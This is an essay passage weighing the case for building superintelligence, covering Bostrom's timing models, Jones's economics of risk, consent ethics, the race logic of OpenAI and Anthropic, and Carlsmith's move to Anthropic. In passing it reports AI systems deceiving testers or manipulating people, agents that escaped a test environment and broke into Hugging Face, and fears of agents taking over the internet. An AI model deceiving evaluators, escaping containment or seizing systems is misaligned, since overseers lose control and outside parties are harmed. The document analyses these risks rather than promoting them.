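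Bostrom then refines the model. If people care less about the distant future, they should usually wait longer. If life afterwards would be not only longer but twice as good, they should wait less. If a person's thousandth year is worth less to them than their fiftieth, they should wait longer. With all of these refinements included, people who start at a 50% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year should wait 8.4 years and launch when the risk is still about 21%.

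### Accepting a risk and hurrying toward it

If success would give everyone 1,000 more years of life, people who died during a five-year delay would miss those years. At 170,000 deaths a day, that would be about 310 million people, or 3.7% of everyone alive.

| Choice | Chance of living to the launch | Chance that it goes well | Expected further years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now at 10% risk | 100% | 90% | 900 |
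| Wait five years, until the risk is 5% | 96.3% | 95% | 915 |
| Wait five years, until the risk is 8% | 96.3% | 92% | 886 |

The last column leaves out the years people live while they wait, which would add almost five years to the figure for each delayed launch. With those years included, the delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 7%.

All three choices are vastly better for the average person than the 40 years they have now. So even someone who cares only about staying alive could accept a 10% risk and still want to wait. A researcher who says that a cure for ageing is worth a 10% chance of extinction has given a reason to launch at some point, but not to hurry. To defend hurrying, the researcher also has to believe that five more years of safety work would lower the risk by less than about three percentage points. Few people who make the benefit argument say this, and believing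 it would mean expecting fairly little from safety research.

Bostrom's own model would give a different answer here because it assumes that one person in 40 dies every year, a simplification that favours speed. That rate is reasonable as an average over a lifetime, but most people die when they are old, and most people now alive are not old. The model has about 200 million deaths in its first year, compared with 62 million at the actual rate of 170,000 a day. Over five years, almost 12% of people die in the model instead of 3.7%, and at that rate launching now would beat waiting even if waiting cut the risk to 5%.

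This matters for the estimates that AI researchers actually give. If the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is immediately. With the real death rate of about 0.75%, it is nearly five years from now. Even that wait is slightly too long, because any group's death rate rises as its members age. Bostrom reasonably advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, but most of the argument in the field is about the difference between launching now and launching in five years.

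### When to pause

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause before releasing it at full scale. He argues that safety researchers today can only study weaker systems and guess. Once that system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the safety work.

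He models this as a burst of progress in which the risk shrinks at 70% a year for the first three or four months and at 25% for the following year, cutting it nearly in half. After that, the risk shrinks by 5% to 10% a year, and eventually by 2%. If such a system is five years away and the risk today is 20%, the best pause in the model is four to nine months. If the risk today is 50%, it is about sixteen months. When developers can also control how fast they reach such a system, the best choice in the model is often to speed up.

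The burst is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives reasons to doubt it in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He points out that testing works only if the system can't deceive its testers, and that they can't rely on the tests to find out whether it can. They also have to switch the system on before they know whether it is safe, and a system that is very good at manipulating people could manipulate them first. If he is right, researchers would learn least from the real system when it was most dangerous.

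The advice is also hard for companies in a race to follow. They are already happy to develop the technology quickly, but slowing down near the end would lose them their lead, which Bostrom writes is currently a few months for anyone who has one. A company that can pause for three months can't pause for sixteen unless its rivals stop too. He sees some room for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors to check. But he also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and use up people's patience, push the work toward armies or less scrupulous countries, or become a permanent ban. These dangers are real, but several would come from a badly enforced pause, so they are equally reasons to enforce one well.

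Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote it as though it did. Three days after the first replies there, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covered the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026), under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although a line beneath mentioned pausing near the end.

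### What wealth is worth, and what years are worth

Besides lengthening lives, superintelligence might make everyone rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) works out how much risk that would justify. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any point. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so eventually they should switch it off.

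Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they spend in a year. They should stop running the AI when that figure reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. How soon it reaches ten depends on how fast extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income is worth as much to people as the one before, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start in either case.

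In his second model, all the risk comes on the day people adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Value of each further doubling of income | 10% growth, same lifespan | Infinite wealth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

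Surprisingly, the middle column shows that even infinite wealth barely raises the limit on acceptable risk in the two lower rows, because there is a ceiling on how much good money can do anyone. Jones finds the top row unappealing, since it would have people accept nearly any chance of extinction for enough money, and much of economics assumes something closer to the other rows. His model has no such ceiling for longer life, which is also in the same units as the risk because both are about dying. Doubling the lifespan therefore makes a risk of more than one in four acceptable.

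The benefit argument therefore depends almost entirely on medicine. A researcher who expects superintelligence to bring great riches but no great gain in lifespan should, on the lower rows, refuse a 10% risk. One who expects it to cure ageing can accept a much higher risk, but must then ask whether something less dangerous could do the same. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would delay the best launch date considerably, perhaps by decades. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained, with some justice, that Bostrom models eight scenarios for safety research but never estimates how likely such treatments are.

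Jones acknowledges that he also left out the possibility of waiting for the risk to fall. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), and after he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, some pauses turned out to be optimal.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's main advice in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) was close to the opposite, that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. He estimated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support so many people that every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. On that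 view, both of the five-year waits in the example above are worthwhile, including the one that only lowers the risk to 8%.

Bostrom had already noted in his 2003 essay that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people might die of old age before the benefits came. He works that case out in his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. When critics objected, he replied in the discussion of the paper that he doesn't endorse considering only existing people, all things considered, but regards that view as one voice in a "moral parliament".

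Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought that a view counting only people now alive should be given no weight. He likened it to not wanting to die and not minding killing other people to avoid it. That comparison is unfair, since the view gives equal weight to all eight billion people now alive. His better argument was that if any earlier generation had reasoned this way, it would have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here. He also suggested asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Nearly anyone would call that a catastrophe, but it is hard to explain why if only people now alive count.

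Even modest concern for later generations greatly changes the results. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's second model for people willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for those who come after them. With a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%, and these people could still expect to live for another thousand years.

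The restricted view also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Jones's model does the same, though Jones notes that many people instinctively disagree. One critic argued that, by the arithmetic of Bostrom's simplest model, it would be just as good to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people is different from allowing technology to advance. The second distinction is less help to someone who is personally building the technology.

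### The patient who chooses

A heart patient chooses his own operation, but a few thousand people at a handful of companies would make the choice about superintelligence for everyone. Kulveit complained that Bostrom's paper treats the patient's wishes as irrelevant and leaves the date of the surgery to a planner. Bostrom answered that one can study what would be good for the patient without deciding who should have the final say. That is a reasonable defence of a philosophy paper, but it doesn't cover a researcher who reads the paper and goes to work on superintelligence, because the researcher is helping to make the decision.

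In another of Häggström's comparisons, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you would refuse. The comparison is harsh on AI companies, since curing disease is worth more than saving five minutes, but the companies, unlike the driver, have not asked the people they put at risk.

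People also differ widely in the risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the benefits of AI. Aaronson's own is 2%, according to Häggström. The 10% chance that some researchers expect is five times that limit. If each company applies its own limit, the one with the highest limit goes first and exposes everyone else to the same risk.

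Yet asking everyone can't mean giving everyone a veto. Häggström takes this problem from Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk. Informed consent in medicine includes the right to opt out. If each person on Earth could stop a large project by opting out, nobody could ever build anything that affects many people. But without that right, some people will bear a risk they never agreed to.

Philosophers have therefore looked for a standard weaker than consent. Hansson himself proposes in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that we may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The usual example is road traffic, where drivers endanger one another but all get to travel. Johann Frick argues similarly in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that a risk can be justifiable if taking it is in each person's interest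 beforehand. For example, a vaccine may give every child in a country the best available prospect even though it will fail to protect a few of them, and none of their parents could reasonably have objected in advance.

This is probably the best defence of Bostrom's argument. If launching superintelligence lengthens everybody's expected life, nobody has a complaint, even if they were never asked. But the launch has to be better for each person than the alternatives, including waiting. In the worked example, most people would do better with a five-year delay that halves the risk, but a woman of 85 might not. If she has an even chance of living another five years, she can expect 900 more years if the launch happens now and about 475 if it is delayed. Her complaint against delay is as serious as a young mother's complaint against haste, and no launch date would satisfy them both.

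Bostrom recognises this conflict, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. Jones's model supports the same conclusion for the poor. AI researchers are mostly young, healthy and extremely well paid, so by this reasoning their own interests should make them more cautious than most people. They can say they are taking the risk for the sake of the sick and the poor, but they haven't asked those people, some of whom have grandchildren who would also be put at risk.

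The argument also assumes that the sick and the poor would get the treatment. Bostrom's models give the longer life to everyone who survives. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatment. Everybody would carry the risk, but the average lifespan would hardly change. Another worried that whoever controls the superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death and isn't in the models. Either outcome would fail Hansson's test of fairness even if nobody died.

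Some people don't want to live for a thousand years, and some care more about humanity's survival than about their own lifespan. A defender of the argument could say they are confused about what is good for them. Häggström, in a direct reply to Bostrom, calls this paternalism. He writes that he doesn't object to all paternalism, but he does object to a kind that offers people radical life extension together with a 95% chance that everyone is killed.

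Häggström asks for democratic consent rather than a universal veto. That consent would come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that none of this existed. A vote wouldn't fully answer de Garis's Terrans, but it would at least ask the people who bear the risk.

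## OpenAI and Anthropic: the argument that careful people should build it first

Someone who accepts Bostrom's case for building superintelligence still has to decide who should build it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both answered that it should be people more careful than those already building it. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 because they did not trust Google with the technology. In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic after falling out with OpenAI's executives, and said they wanted to put safety first.

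### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". The exchange later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes it.

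The feared rival was DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. At the trial in April 2026 he testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", as Fortune (2026) reported.

The founders planned precautions. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and a nonprofit to own the technology. Researchers' pay would not depend on what they built, and the board would have to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

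Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent not named in the exhibits warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, replied that the company could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was right for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". Nobody in the exchange asked whether a second serious competitor would make Google hurry.

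The founders soon distrusted one another too. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we," Sutskever wrote to Musk in 2017 (The Tech Emails Files). (Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most of what people can.) Sutskever argued that OpenAI should not give Musk the chance to become a dictator either. Musk then proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company, though he wrote that even then the chance of being "a counterweight to Google" was small (Fortune, 2024). He left OpenAI in 2018.

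Dario Amodei helped lead the OpenAI teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT, before he left to found Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls a "haunting question" about whether to work in the field. He decided that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully the builders work and are not fixed, so a careful company could make the world safer than it would be otherwise.

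Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic is supposed to show that a company can use careful practices and still succeed, so that other companies copy them. When candidates accept a job because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail".

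Anthropic also explains its strategy to its own AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the character the company wants Claude to have and calls the strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. They concede that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic still takes "full responsibility", and apologises to Claude for any needless harm, in case Claude can be harmed. The passage is unusual for a company to publish, but it includes no apology to the people who bear the risk.

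### Four premises

Both companies rely on roughly the same argument:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not we do.
2. We are more careful than the others.
3. Being at the front lets us lower the risk.
4. Our joining the race adds less danger than it removes.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook because the first three seem sufficient. A careful company can do excellent safety work and still make the world more dangerous if its arrival makes everyone hurry.

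Suppose two companies are racing to build superintelligence, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A third, more careful company considers joining. It would have a one-in-three chance of winning and, if it won, only a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe.

| What happens | Risk if a rival wins | Risk if the careful company wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
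| The careful company stays out | 20% | – | 20% |
| It joins and nothing else changes | 20% | 10% | 16.7% |
| It joins and rivals copy its safety methods | 16% | 10% | 14% |
| It joins and everyone hurries | 24% | 14% | 20.7% |
| It joins, everyone hurries, and rivals copy its methods | 20% | 14% | 18% |

Let *q* be the careful company's chance of winning, *R* the rivals' risk and *C* its own. Let *b* be the amount by which copying lowers the rivals' risk, and *h* the amount by which hurrying raises everyone's. Joining makes the world safer when

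*q*(*R* − *C*) + (1 − *q*)*b* > *h*

In the last row, the left side comes to 6 percentage points and the right side to 4, so joining helps. If the company had only a 5% chance of winning and nobody copied it, the benefit of its carefulness would be half a point, and a little extra hurry would cancel that. To help, a careful company therefore has to be near the front or widely imitated. But a strong company near the front also frightens its rivals most. Amodei acknowledges this "real tension". He says his Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but being ahead "also accelerates the field".

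The example assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome. Suppose instead that every company eventually builds its own, and that each could independently cause a catastrophe. Two companies with a 20% chance each would create a total risk of 36%, and a third with a 10% chance would raise it to about 42%. In that case, a careful newcomer lowers the total risk only if its work makes the other companies' systems less dangerous. Amodei expects that it will, because he thinks carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

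### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

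Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each such win is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

so the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* at 1, it comes out as follows.

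| Number of teams | Risk at full enmity (*e* = 1) | Risk at half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In the table, the risk rises with each added team and falls sharply as enmity between teams decreases. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and merging them.

None of the teams in the model is unusually careful, but one can be added. With two teams at full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50%. If a third joins and cuts corners to keep up with them, the risk rises to 67%. If it instead takes every possible precaution and the others carry on as before, the risk falls only to about 48%, because the careful team wins only about one race in 24.

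More teams can make the race safer, however, when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters far more than cutting corners. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team seldom beats several others. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from an already fairly low 2.1% to 0.9%.

The model makes the race argument look bad partly because of what it leaves out. It assumes that safety work always slows a team down and that no team's safety research helps another, whereas Amodei's whole strategy is for other companies to copy good methods. It also leaves out agreements between teams, which the leaders of both companies now say they want.

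### How the premises have held up

Altman's belief that nobody could stop AI was reasonable in 2015. Google was rich and well ahead, and neural networks had already begun to work. But even if someone was going to build it eventually, that doesn't excuse a company that brings the danger forward by several years.

The journalist Karen Hao, who has written a history of OpenAI, concluded that no other company or investor put comparable sums into scaling up language models until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Google's own researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but its executives held back until ChatGPT alarmed them. Amodei had pushed for GPT-3 to be as large as the available chips allowed, over colleagues who wanted to go more gradually. He wanted to get ahead and then take time before releasing the model.

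If Hao is right, OpenAI did a good deal to start the race it had expected to join. This can't be tested, and computing power was getting cheaper every year, so another company might well have made the same discovery by 2025. Still, it seems plausible that without OpenAI the discovery would have come a few years later. The first premise has also come true partly because people acted on it. Musk later founded xAI and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. With OpenAI and Anthropic, that makes four companies whose founders thought they should build superintelligence instead of the people already building it.

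There is evidence that Anthropic has been more careful than a purely commercial company would be. It had a working version of Claude in 2022 but released it only after ChatGPT was out. It publishes reports on its models' risks and has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though outsiders can't easily measure how much.

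But both companies have loosened promises that made them different. OpenAI's founders described it in 2015 as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", and four years later it created a for-profit company. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. In February 2026 it gave up its promise to stop even if others did not, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

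That reason is the race argument again. Askell and Carlsmith describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, because it pays for frontier research and gives the company influence. This reasoning makes nearly any single compromise look justified, since falling behind always looks worse. Critics can argue, without supposing that anybody is lying, that sincere people could make a series of compromises, each for the sake of safety, and end up with a company much like the ones they meant to replace.

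Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition offers less protection than it seems to, because hardly any evidence could show that safe AI is impossible, and a company could go on believing it is possible while failing to achieve it. A more useful condition would depend on what Anthropic itself can do by the time its models become dangerous.

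The third premise, that being at the front lets a company lower the risk, has some support too. In 2017 Amodei, Christiano and others published an early and influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind people prefer. Companies across the industry now use this method to make models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and the success of ChatGPT brought in money that sped up development across the industry. In the formula, this safety work increased both *b* and *h*.

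On the fourth premise, the case against OpenAI looks stronger than the case against Anthropic. OpenAI entered a field with one feared leader, and its success drew in the rest. By 2021 others were already starting to build large language models, so Anthropic probably did less to speed up the race, although its founders had helped create that situation in their previous jobs. Amodei says that Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record "validates the overall strategy". This is a judgement, because he can't know what the world would look like without Anthropic, and he has an interest in reaching it.

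### The builders ask for limits

In September 2026 several leaders of these companies said publicly that the race was going too fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The month before, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its work on frontier models. Pachocki also argued that the companies could not deal with the risks alone and needed common standards, Outlook Business reported.

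In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development but stressed that he did not mean halting it. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that the United States seek an agreement with China.

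When thousands of people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because researchers could learn little from models that weak. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are advanced enough to make an extra year or two of study worthwhile. This is close to Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause near the end. The argument is reasonable for laboratory work but less convincing for laws and treaties, which take years to write and don't require advanced models to work on. A slower pace from 2023 would have left more time for them.

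On 23 September, executives from three leading AI companies briefed the UN Security Council (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He and Altman asked for shared testing standards and strict oversight (Open Magazine, *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN*, 2026).

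The American government has answered the companies with their own argument. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, argued that month that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't", Axios reported. Amodei partly agrees. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The race argument therefore applies to countries as well as companies, and even a perfect agreement among American companies would not answer it.

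In November Amodei outlined a law that would include outside audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

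Pachocki had suggested basing a limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower number. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. He called perplexity an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, so a company could stay under the limit and put its effort into the later stage, reinforcement learning.

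Within weeks, one company had disclosed something valuable and its main rival had done the same, which is the sort of imitation Amodei hopes for. In *Racing to the Precipice*, however, the risk with two teams at full enmity and *µ* at 1 rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn how able they are, because a close race tempts the leader to cut corners. Sharing figures without agreeing on limits could therefore make the race more dangerous. But the companies can hardly agree on a limit without a way to see who has reached it.

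### Is it consistent to keep going?

A company can believe without contradiction that everyone should go slower, that going slower alone would achieve little, and that it should therefore continue while asking for a rule. This is true even if the company is making a fortune. Similarly, a driver who keeps up with traffic at 80 miles an hour can campaign for a limit of 60 without hypocrisy, because slowing down alone might cause an accident and wouldn't make anyone else slow down.

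The comparison to traffic is too favorable to the companies in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic are in front and help set the speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he asked for a slowdown. Karpf's main worry is that an industry in this position would end up regulating itself, and he is right that it shouldn't. But a cap on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first and give those behind a chance to catch up, so greed alone would be an odd reason for a leader to request one.

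The driver could also leave the road, an option the comparison hides. Drivers who thought the traffic had a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody, including people who weren't on the road, would need a very good reason to keep driving. A careful company's reason is that its presence makes the other companies safer. Its request for a speed limit can be sincere without justifying its decision to keep driving. That justification still depends on the third and fourth premises.

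A company's actions when a limit would hurt its interests are better evidence of its sincerity than its essays. OpenAI paused part of its work in August, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked it for publishing its figures "at a real cost to itself". Anthropic let the evaluators in before any law required it. But the New York politician Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios. If that is accurate, OpenAI was campaigning for limits while working to undermine their enforcement. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require, which may be true but doesn't answer the accusation.

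In June 2015, Altman told Musk that the right plan for a letter calling for regulation was "to wait for this to get going" and then release it with a message about what constraints the world needed, now that they were building AI themselves. A charitable reading is that people listen more to a builder who asks for rules than to a bystander. But the plan also meant that OpenAI would start building before it asked for limits, and by then other companies had a reason to follow it.

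*People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary by the education writer Downes (2026) on the OpenAI proposal of the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". But a limit that rises with better safeguards is still a limit as long as someone outside the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough, though Downes has a point if the company decides for itself.

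Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this commits OpenAI to stop if it can't keep control, even while a less careful rival carries on, which may be more than they intended. But OpenAI's founding argument in 2015 was that if someone was going to build superintelligence anyway, OpenAI should build it first. OpenAI can't follow both in that situation, and Altman and Brockman would have to say which takes priority.

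## Joe Carlsmith: joining Anthropic while expecting a serious chance of catastrophe

An employee has less to justify than the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who started a company, but also has much less say in what the company does. In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, where he led a team that studied the risks of advanced AI. He explained his decision at length and included most of the arguments against it.

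### What he believes about his employer

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that superintelligence destroys "the entire future of the human species." He sees a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it, and he thinks everyone who chooses to work there should face this. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person, and a wiser world would forbid Anthropic and the other companies now trying to build superintelligence from building it yet.

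He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising one he could, which amounted to getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that people can control a superintelligence without first making large, rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, weaker AIs would have to make those advances quickly, while people struggled to check their work and some of the AIs perhaps tried to undermine it. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agreed in September 2026 that the company has no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

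Carlsmith also doesn't think that cures and wealth justify the present risk. Even a selfish person, he thinks, would probably do better to wait a few years while safety improves. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else might build superintelligence anyway. He adds that people can misuse this argument too, for example when they really just "want to be part of the action".

### How he gets from there to the job

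Carlsmith first asks whether Anthropic does more good than harm, and thinks it probably does. A frontier lab can study the most advanced models and publish what it learns, show the public how these models misbehave, set an example for other companies and support regulation. He guesses that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

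Carlsmith is less sure of this than he would like to be. The comparison is shaky because, as he points out, it requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and some of them might be more useful elsewhere. He is also wary of counting on the company to do good things that would cripple its business. This caution is sensible, but it weakens his case, because stopping at the right moment could be the most valuable thing Anthropic ever does and would also hurt its business the most. The company's record so far supports his guess only modestly.

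Carlsmith then argues that the answer doesn't settle whether he should join. A new employee normally strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one normally does harm. But a particular person's work can do enough good to outweigh that harm.

As an invented example, suppose a company with 5,000 staff raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The average employee's share is a 1 in 500,000 chance of extinction, or 16,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. A safety researcher who contributes a quarter as much to the company's success as the average employee adds 4,000 expected deaths, so their research has to prevent more than 4,000 to do any good overall. If they could prevent 10,000 expected deaths in another job, the research has to prevent more than 14,000 to be the better choice.

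Carlsmith's doubt is mostly about how the job compares with others he could take, and he declines to explain his thinking on this. That is understandable in a public essay about his own career, but it leaves out the most important step in his argument.

Carlsmith's job was to help design Claude's constitution. He raises the objection that most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey such documents. Anyone can write "do not take over the world", and the hard part is building an AI that complies. He gives this some weight but replies that an obedient AI could also cause a disaster by following flawed instructions too well, as happened when King Midas was granted his wish for gold. He adds that much behaviour will fall between obeying and disobeying, and that the content of the instructions may affect how well training instils them. These replies make the job look worthwhile, though they don't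 show that it addresses the largest part of the risk.

Carlsmith got the influence he hoped for. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026, about two months after he started, with Askell and Carlsmith as its lead authors.

### Rules against taking part

Like George the chemist, someone could accept that a job does more good than harm and still think it wrong to take. Carlsmith raises this possibility in a footnote but doesn't try to settle it. He reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to work there, including at companies he thinks are worse than Anthropic. His examples at Anthropic are Hubinger and another safety researcher, Ethan Perez. If the intuition is reliable, a rule against ever working for harmful institutions must be wrong.

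Carlsmith is probably right that the flat rule is too strict. Few people would condemn a doctor who treats the inmates of an unjust prison, though the doctor doesn't make the prison more profitable, as a researcher may do for an AI company. Carlsmith's evidence also consists of people he knows and evidently admires, which makes it hard to separate a judgment about the job from a judgment about the person.

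### When other people are making the same choice

Another objection is that Carlsmith isn't choosing alone, because others who think like him will probably choose as he does. The standard way to study this is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose you run one of two companies, and each can race or hold back. The table shows how well things turn out for your company.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
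|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 1 |

You get one more point by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so you both race and get 1 point each, although you could both have had 3.

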